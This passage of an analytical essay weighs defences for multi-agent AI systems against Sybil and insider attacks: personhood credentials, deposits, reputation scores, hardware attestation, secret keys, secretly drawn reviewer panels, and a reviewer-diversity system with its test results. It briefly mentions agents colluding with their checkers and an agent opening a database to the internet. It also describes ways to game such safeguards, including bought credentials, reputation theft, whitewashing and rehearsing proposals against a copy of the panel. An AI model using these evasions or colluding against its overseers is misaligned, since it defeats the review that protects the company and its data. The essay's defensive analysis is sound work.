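Somebody has to certify the owners, and Douceur concluded that large systems need such an authority. *Clear Human Web* (2026) proposes leaving this to EU member states, which already keep records of their citizens' identities. Each person could vouch for programs up to a quota, and websites would receive only confirmation that some person has vouched for the program. The company would still have to count people rather than programs, because with a quota of ten, one person could supply all ten of its agents. Counting firms works less well, since in many countries one person can cheaply register a dozen.

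Technical standards for agent identity are at an early stage. Xia and colleagues found 13 Ethereum standards written directly for AI or agents, of which only two were final, though they note that projects often use draft standards too.

### Credentials for sale

A credential shows that a distinct person obtained it, but that person may have sold it since. In 2023, journalists reported a trade in accounts for Worldcoin, a system that scans people's irises so that nobody can register twice. Some accounts cost about $30. At that price, an attacker could buy eleven credentials for $330 and outvote the company's ten honest agents. That isn't much more of an obstacle than renting eleven chips at $22 an hour.

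Large systems get much better protection. Outvoting Moltbook's 17,000 owners would cost about $510,000 at the same price, and the attacker would have to find 17,000 willing sellers without any of them revealing the plan. *AI Identity* (2026) similarly notes that human collusion requires willing participants, while a Sybil attack by agents requires only enough compute.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) states a theorem that its identity system resists Sybil attacks and impersonation, given certain assumptions about the cryptography and the system. The owner of a real credential can still sell it, even if cryptography stops other people from forging one.

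Identifiers can also reduce people's privacy, because anyone could use them to follow a person's agents from site to site. *Clear Human Web* describes a scheme called SyRA that gives each person one pseudonym per site. Roughly speaking, software makes the pseudonym by combining a secret in the person's credential with the site's name. A person always gets the same pseudonym on a given site and so can't register twice, but two sites can't tell that their pseudonyms belong to one person. This also means that a scammer banned from one market can start at the next with a clean record.

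### Stolen keys

An agent proves its identity by signing messages with a secret key. If an intruder takes over the agent, every cryptographic check still passes while the agent follows the intruder's instructions, as *AI Identity* describes. The intruder also gets the agent's reputation. Nichols and colleagues call this reputation theft.

Hundreds of copies of an agent can use the same credential at once. A vote counter can handle this by accepting one vote per credential, but a system that rewards agents for the number of jobs they complete can't, because hundreds of copies really do complete more jobs than one.

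If credentials expire after an hour, a thief who copies one and leaves can use it for an hour at most, but an intruder who still controls the agent can keep renewing it.

Losing the issuer's key is much worse, because anyone with the key that certifies people could invent as many people as they liked for free. In 2023, hackers based in China used a Microsoft signing key they had obtained to forge login tokens and read email at about 25 organisations.

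### What a deposit deters

Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AgentCity*, propose a blockchain-based economy in which every agent has a responsible human owner, who loses money if the agent misbehaves. They give a condition for deterring a single agent, which in simpler notation is

$$P \times s \times c > g.$$

Here *P* is the chance of catching the agent, *s* is its deposit, *c* is the share it forfeits and *g* is what it could gain.

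If the company requires a $10,000 deposit per agent, catches half of the cheats and keeps their full deposits, it deters anyone who would gain less than $5,000 by cheating. If the customer database is worth $1 million to a thief, the deposit would have to exceed $2 million, and few honest partners would pay that.

Deposits also deter false identities less than their size suggests, because an attacker who isn't caught gets the money back. Eleven identities would tie up $110,000, but at 5 per cent interest, holding that deposit costs only about $460 a month.

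Deposits work best when anyone can verify the offence. On Ethereum, a participant who signs two conflicting blocks loses part of its deposit, and the two signatures are the proof. The penalty grows with the number of offenders caught at around the same time, and can take the whole deposit if they hold a third of the total stake. This targets coordinated attacks, but it also hits honest operators whose shared software has a bug, so operators have a financial reason to run different software.

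There is no such proof that an agent approved a harmful rule on purpose. If the company punished every wrong approval, honest partners would protect their money by rejecting everything. AgentCity leaves hard cases to a panel of human adjudicators who put up their own deposits. If seven adjudicators' deposits add up to the value of a project, bribing five costs at least 71 per cent of that value. Ruan and Zhang call such bribery economically irrational, but an attacker who could take the whole project might still make a profit of up to 29 per cent of its value.

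AgentCity acknowledges that an owner who accepts the loss can keep misbehaving until somebody detects it. It also assumes that most owners act in good faith, so it replaces the assumption of an honest majority of compute with that of an honest majority of people, which may well be easier to achieve.

### Patient attackers

AgentCity also gives each agent a reputation, ρ (rho), which starts at 0.5 and changes after every task:

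$$\rho_{t+1} = \lambda \rho_t + (1-\lambda) S_t.$$

*S* is the agent's score on its latest task, and λ (lambda) sets how slowly its reputation changes. If λ is 0.9, a thief's agent that does 20 tasks perfectly reaches a reputation of 0.94. If it then betrays its employer and scores zero, its reputation falls to 0.85, and nine more perfect tasks bring it back to 0.94. The agent would also risk its deposit, but the loss of reputation alone is a small penalty.

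A thief who runs the defenders' model can earn this record as easily as the defenders can, and is paid for the work while earning it. People have been this patient without AI. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years doing useful work on XZ Utils, a compression tool included in most versions of Linux, and became one of its maintainers. In early 2024, Jia Tan added a hidden way into computers that used the tool. A Microsoft engineer found it because logins had become about half a second slower.

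*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes keeping a separate record for each kind of task. This would make it harder for a patient attacker to build up trust, because trust earned on easy work wouldn't carry over to valuable work. In the paper's example, one agent has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92 per cent success rate. Another has done far less debugging but has completed 30 expert-checked security audits with an 85 per cent success rate. For an audit of software that handles $10 million, the system ignores the debugging records and ranks the second agent higher.

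Chishti and colleagues haven't tested the system, and they list several problems with it. New agents have no record, so they might have to pay larger deposits or start with low-risk tasks. Agents may also collude with the people or programs that check their work, which is a reason to assign checkers at random.

An agent with a bad reputation can abandon it and register again, which Nichols and colleagues call whitewashing. In AgentCity, any agent with a reputation below 0.5 would gain by re-registering unless the registry recognised its owner. Nichols and colleagues expect trust scores to be flawed and recommend using redundant agents to compensate. For the company's vote, that would mean relying again on most of its agents being honest.

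Another approach is to look for agents that vote alike. AgentCity's agents rank all the proposals, and the system flags pairs whose rankings are too similar. Ruan and Zhang calculate how well this works by assuming that honest agents' rankings are unrelated. But honest copies of one model would probably rank proposals similarly and be flagged as conspirators. Real conspirators could also avoid being flagged by varying their lower choices.

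### What attestation can prove

Attestation is cryptographic evidence from hardware about which software a machine is running. As the software loads, the hardware records a hash of each part. The company sends a new random number, which prevents the machine from reusing an old answer. The hardware signs this number together with the hashes, using a key that only that chip has. The company then checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of approved software.

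If one of the hashes covers the model file, the company can catch a partner that promised a large model but runs a small one, or that has secretly retrained the approved one. If another covers the agent's standing instructions, the company can detect whether an intruder has rewritten them. Attestation also helps the company check whether it has restored an agent's original software after an attack.

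However, attackers can also use genuine copies of approved models. In the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, attestation would have confirmed that every copy of Claude was genuine. The attackers misled Claude through their requests, and the company can't approve requests in advance, because agents are meant to handle new ones.

*AI Identity* adds that an attacker can run the same trusted setup on many machines, so attestation doesn't show that agents have different owners. But each chip has its own key, so attestation might provide the register of AI hardware that a vote weighted by compute would need.

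The hardware itself can fail. In 2025, researchers built a device for less than $1,000 that extracted secret keys from servers with up-to-date Intel chips, which let them forge attestations. The attack, called TEE.fail, needs physical access to the machine. An intruder would struggle to get that access at a large data centre, but a stranger who owns the machine that the company is trying to check already has it.

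### Secrets that survive a public model

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay safe even if the enemy captures the equipment. The modern version is that a system should stay secure even if an attacker knows everything except the key. The company should therefore assume that the thief has its model, its voting rule and its agents' instructions.

A key is a much better secret than any of these. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a computer trying a billion billion of them every second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. No realistic majority of compute is enough to guess the key, and running the same model doesn't help. If a key leaks, the company can replace it in minutes, but it can't make a public model private again.

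The company's own records are useful secrets too. Suppose a thief submits a proposal to give a contractor access to the database, but a private record shows that the contract ended last year. Testing the proposal on a copy of the model wouldn't reveal that it would fail, because the thief hasn't seen the record.

The agents must not reveal such records when they explain their decisions. In the experiment by Laws and colleagues, the malicious agents obtained other agents' memories just by asking. Even a yes or no reveals some information, and ten well-chosen questions could identify one partner firm among 1,000. The company can limit how many proposals each partner submits, but this only works if partners can't easily create new identities.

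The defender can also set traps. Nichols and colleagues suggest research on honeypots for AI agents, such as a fake database that exists only to attract intruders. The defender keeps secret which database is fake, and a good trap is one where the thief's copy of the model cannot work that out.

### Drawing the reviewers by lot

Random choices can also be kept secret. Suppose the company has twelve reviewers, and a thief has found a harmful proposal that fools five of them. A randomly chosen panel of five reviews each proposal, and all five must approve it. Only one of the 792 possible panels consists entirely of fooled reviewers.

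If the company picks the panel by a public formula based on the proposal's text, the thief can keep rewording the proposal until the formula selects that panel. This takes about 792 attempts on average, all in private. If the company draws the panel secretly after the thief submits the proposal, each attempt has a 1 in 792 chance of drawing that panel, and the company sees every failure. A thief who loses access after ten rejections has about a 1.3 per cent chance of success.

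The approval rule matters just as much. If a proposal needs only three approvals out of five, it passes a single secret draw 31 per cent of the time.

The company can show afterwards that the draw was fair. It picks a secret number in advance, publishes the number's hash, and calculates each panel from the number and the proposal. When it later reveals the number, anyone can repeat the calculation. But if a proposal fools all twelve reviewers, it makes no difference which five the company draws.

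### Choosing reviewers by their errors

He and Yu, who described the Honest Quorum Problem, also built a system to reduce it. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) starts from a case much like the company's, in which an agent trying to fix a database connection opens the database to the whole internet.

1. The agent submits the change together with the evidence behind it.
2. Software scores the risk and decides whether two, four or seven reviewers are needed.
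3. It adds reviewers one at a time, skipping any whose past errors correlate too closely with those of a reviewer already on the panel. The riskier the change, the less correlation it allows.
4. The reviewers have different roles, such as security auditor or database administrator. They can't change anything or reach the internet, and each signs its vote.
5. The software weights each approval by the reviewer's record and its adjusted confidence. The total has to reach a threshold, and certain roles can veto the change.
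6. A separate program checks the signatures and the choice of panel before the change goes ahead.

If the software can't find a panel with low enough correlations, it rejects the change or passes it to a higher authority.

He and Yu created 500 scenarios, used 100 to measure the reviewers' errors, and tested the system on the rest. The results exclude scenarios without a clear right answer:

| Method | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
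|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| The proposing agent reviews its own change | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Panel running one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Full system without the diversity rule | 6.9% | 4.0% |
| Full system | 0.3% | 3.1% |

Using different models does not explain all of the large drop in unsafe approvals from 21.0 to 0.3 per cent. The one-model panel used only a small, fast model, whereas the full system could also use two leading ones. The specialised roles also helped. When He and Yu replaced them with generic ones, unsafe approvals rose to 14.8 per cent, a larger increase than when they dropped the diversity rule. The system had only four models, so at least two reviewers on a panel of seven always used the same one.

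They also simulated different levels of correlation. With fully correlated errors, the full system approved 8.4 per cent of unsafe changes and the one-model panel 21.0 per cent. Neither panel had independent errors in that simulation, so better models, roles or rules must account for the gap. The one-model panel also approved 21.0 per cent in the main test, the same as with fully correlated errors, which suggests that adding copies of the model helped very little.

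The correlations are hard to measure because only 30 of the scenarios used to measure them were unsafe. If two reviewers each wrongly approve three of the 30, with no overlap, their correlation on those scenarios is −0.11. One shared error would raise it to 0.26, and two would raise it to 0.63. The scenarios also came from templates rather than from real systems.

### Is a mixed panel worth the cost?

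The panel is almost certainly worth the money. Reviewing a high-risk change cost about 8 cents and typically took 4.1 seconds, so a company that makes 10,000 such changes a year would spend about $800 on reviews. If 1 per cent of those changes are unsafe, then at the measured rates an agent reviewing its own work would let through about 18 of the 100 unsafe changes, while the panel would probably let through none. The panel would also reject about 300 safe changes, and the staff time spent sorting those out would probably cost more than the reviews.

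Even if its errors were fully correlated, the panel would let through only about eight unsafe changes, so it would still be worth $800. But that is far more than the measured rate implies, and a company that expected almost none might have dropped its other checks.

Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies often make the same errors. If the accusations about distillation are right, some Chinese models were also trained partly on Claude's answers, so a panel that includes Claude and one of those models might not have independent members.

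AgentCity relies on several model providers because a compromised provider could corrupt every agent that runs its model, including the agents that repeat one another's work to check it. Ruan and Zhang haven't tested this defence. The April 2026 version of their paper has no results yet from the main experiment, which they plan to run mostly on one leading model, with a second model on part of it.

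Using more providers also means that more companies see the data. If each of three providers has an independent 1 per cent chance of a breach in a given year, the chance that at least one of them leaks the company's proposals is about 3 per cent.

The low cost of a review also helps a thief who practises on a private copy of the panel. If one in 300 unsafe proposals passes, finding one that does would cost roughly $25. He and Yu choose the panel by a fixed rule so that a corrupt coordinator can't pick friendly reviewers, but anyone who knows the rule and its inputs can work out the panel in advance. Drawing the panel secretly and keeping records private would make the thief's practice much less reliable, so a mixed panel needs both to stop deliberate attacks as well as accidents.

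### Strength of the evidence

These defences don't give honest parties more compute, so they don't directly restore the second condition, although identity checks can change what counts as a vote.

| Defence | Condition it repairs | What it trusts | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers tied to a person or firm | Nobody can fake weight | The issuer, and owners who protect their keys | Proposal, with some early deployment |
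| Personhood credentials | Nobody can fake weight | The issuer, and people who don't sell | Proof that covers forgery but not sale; deployment, with reported resale |
| Deposits | Nobody can fake weight; agents stay honest | Proof of the offence or fair judges, and attackers who care about the money | Deployment for provable offences; proposal for bad judgement |
| Reputation | Agents stay honest | Past conduct as a guide, and honest checkers | Proposal |
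| Attestation | Nobody can fake weight; agents stay honest, but only as regards altered software | The chip maker, and whoever has physical access | Deployment; experiments that broke it |
| Secret keys | Nobody can fake weight | Whoever stores the keys | Long deployment; proofs that rest on mathematical assumptions |
| Private records and traps | Holding most of the weight is enough | Agents that don't reveal them | Proposal |
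| Secret choice of reviewers | Holding most of the weight is enough | The secret number, and reviewers with different weaknesses | Proof by simple probability; no test with AI agents |
| Semantic Quorum Assurance | Errors are not shared | Measured correlations, and the program that checks the votes | Experiment on invented scenarios |
| Several providers in AgentCity | Errors are not shared | Providers that fail independently | Proposal |
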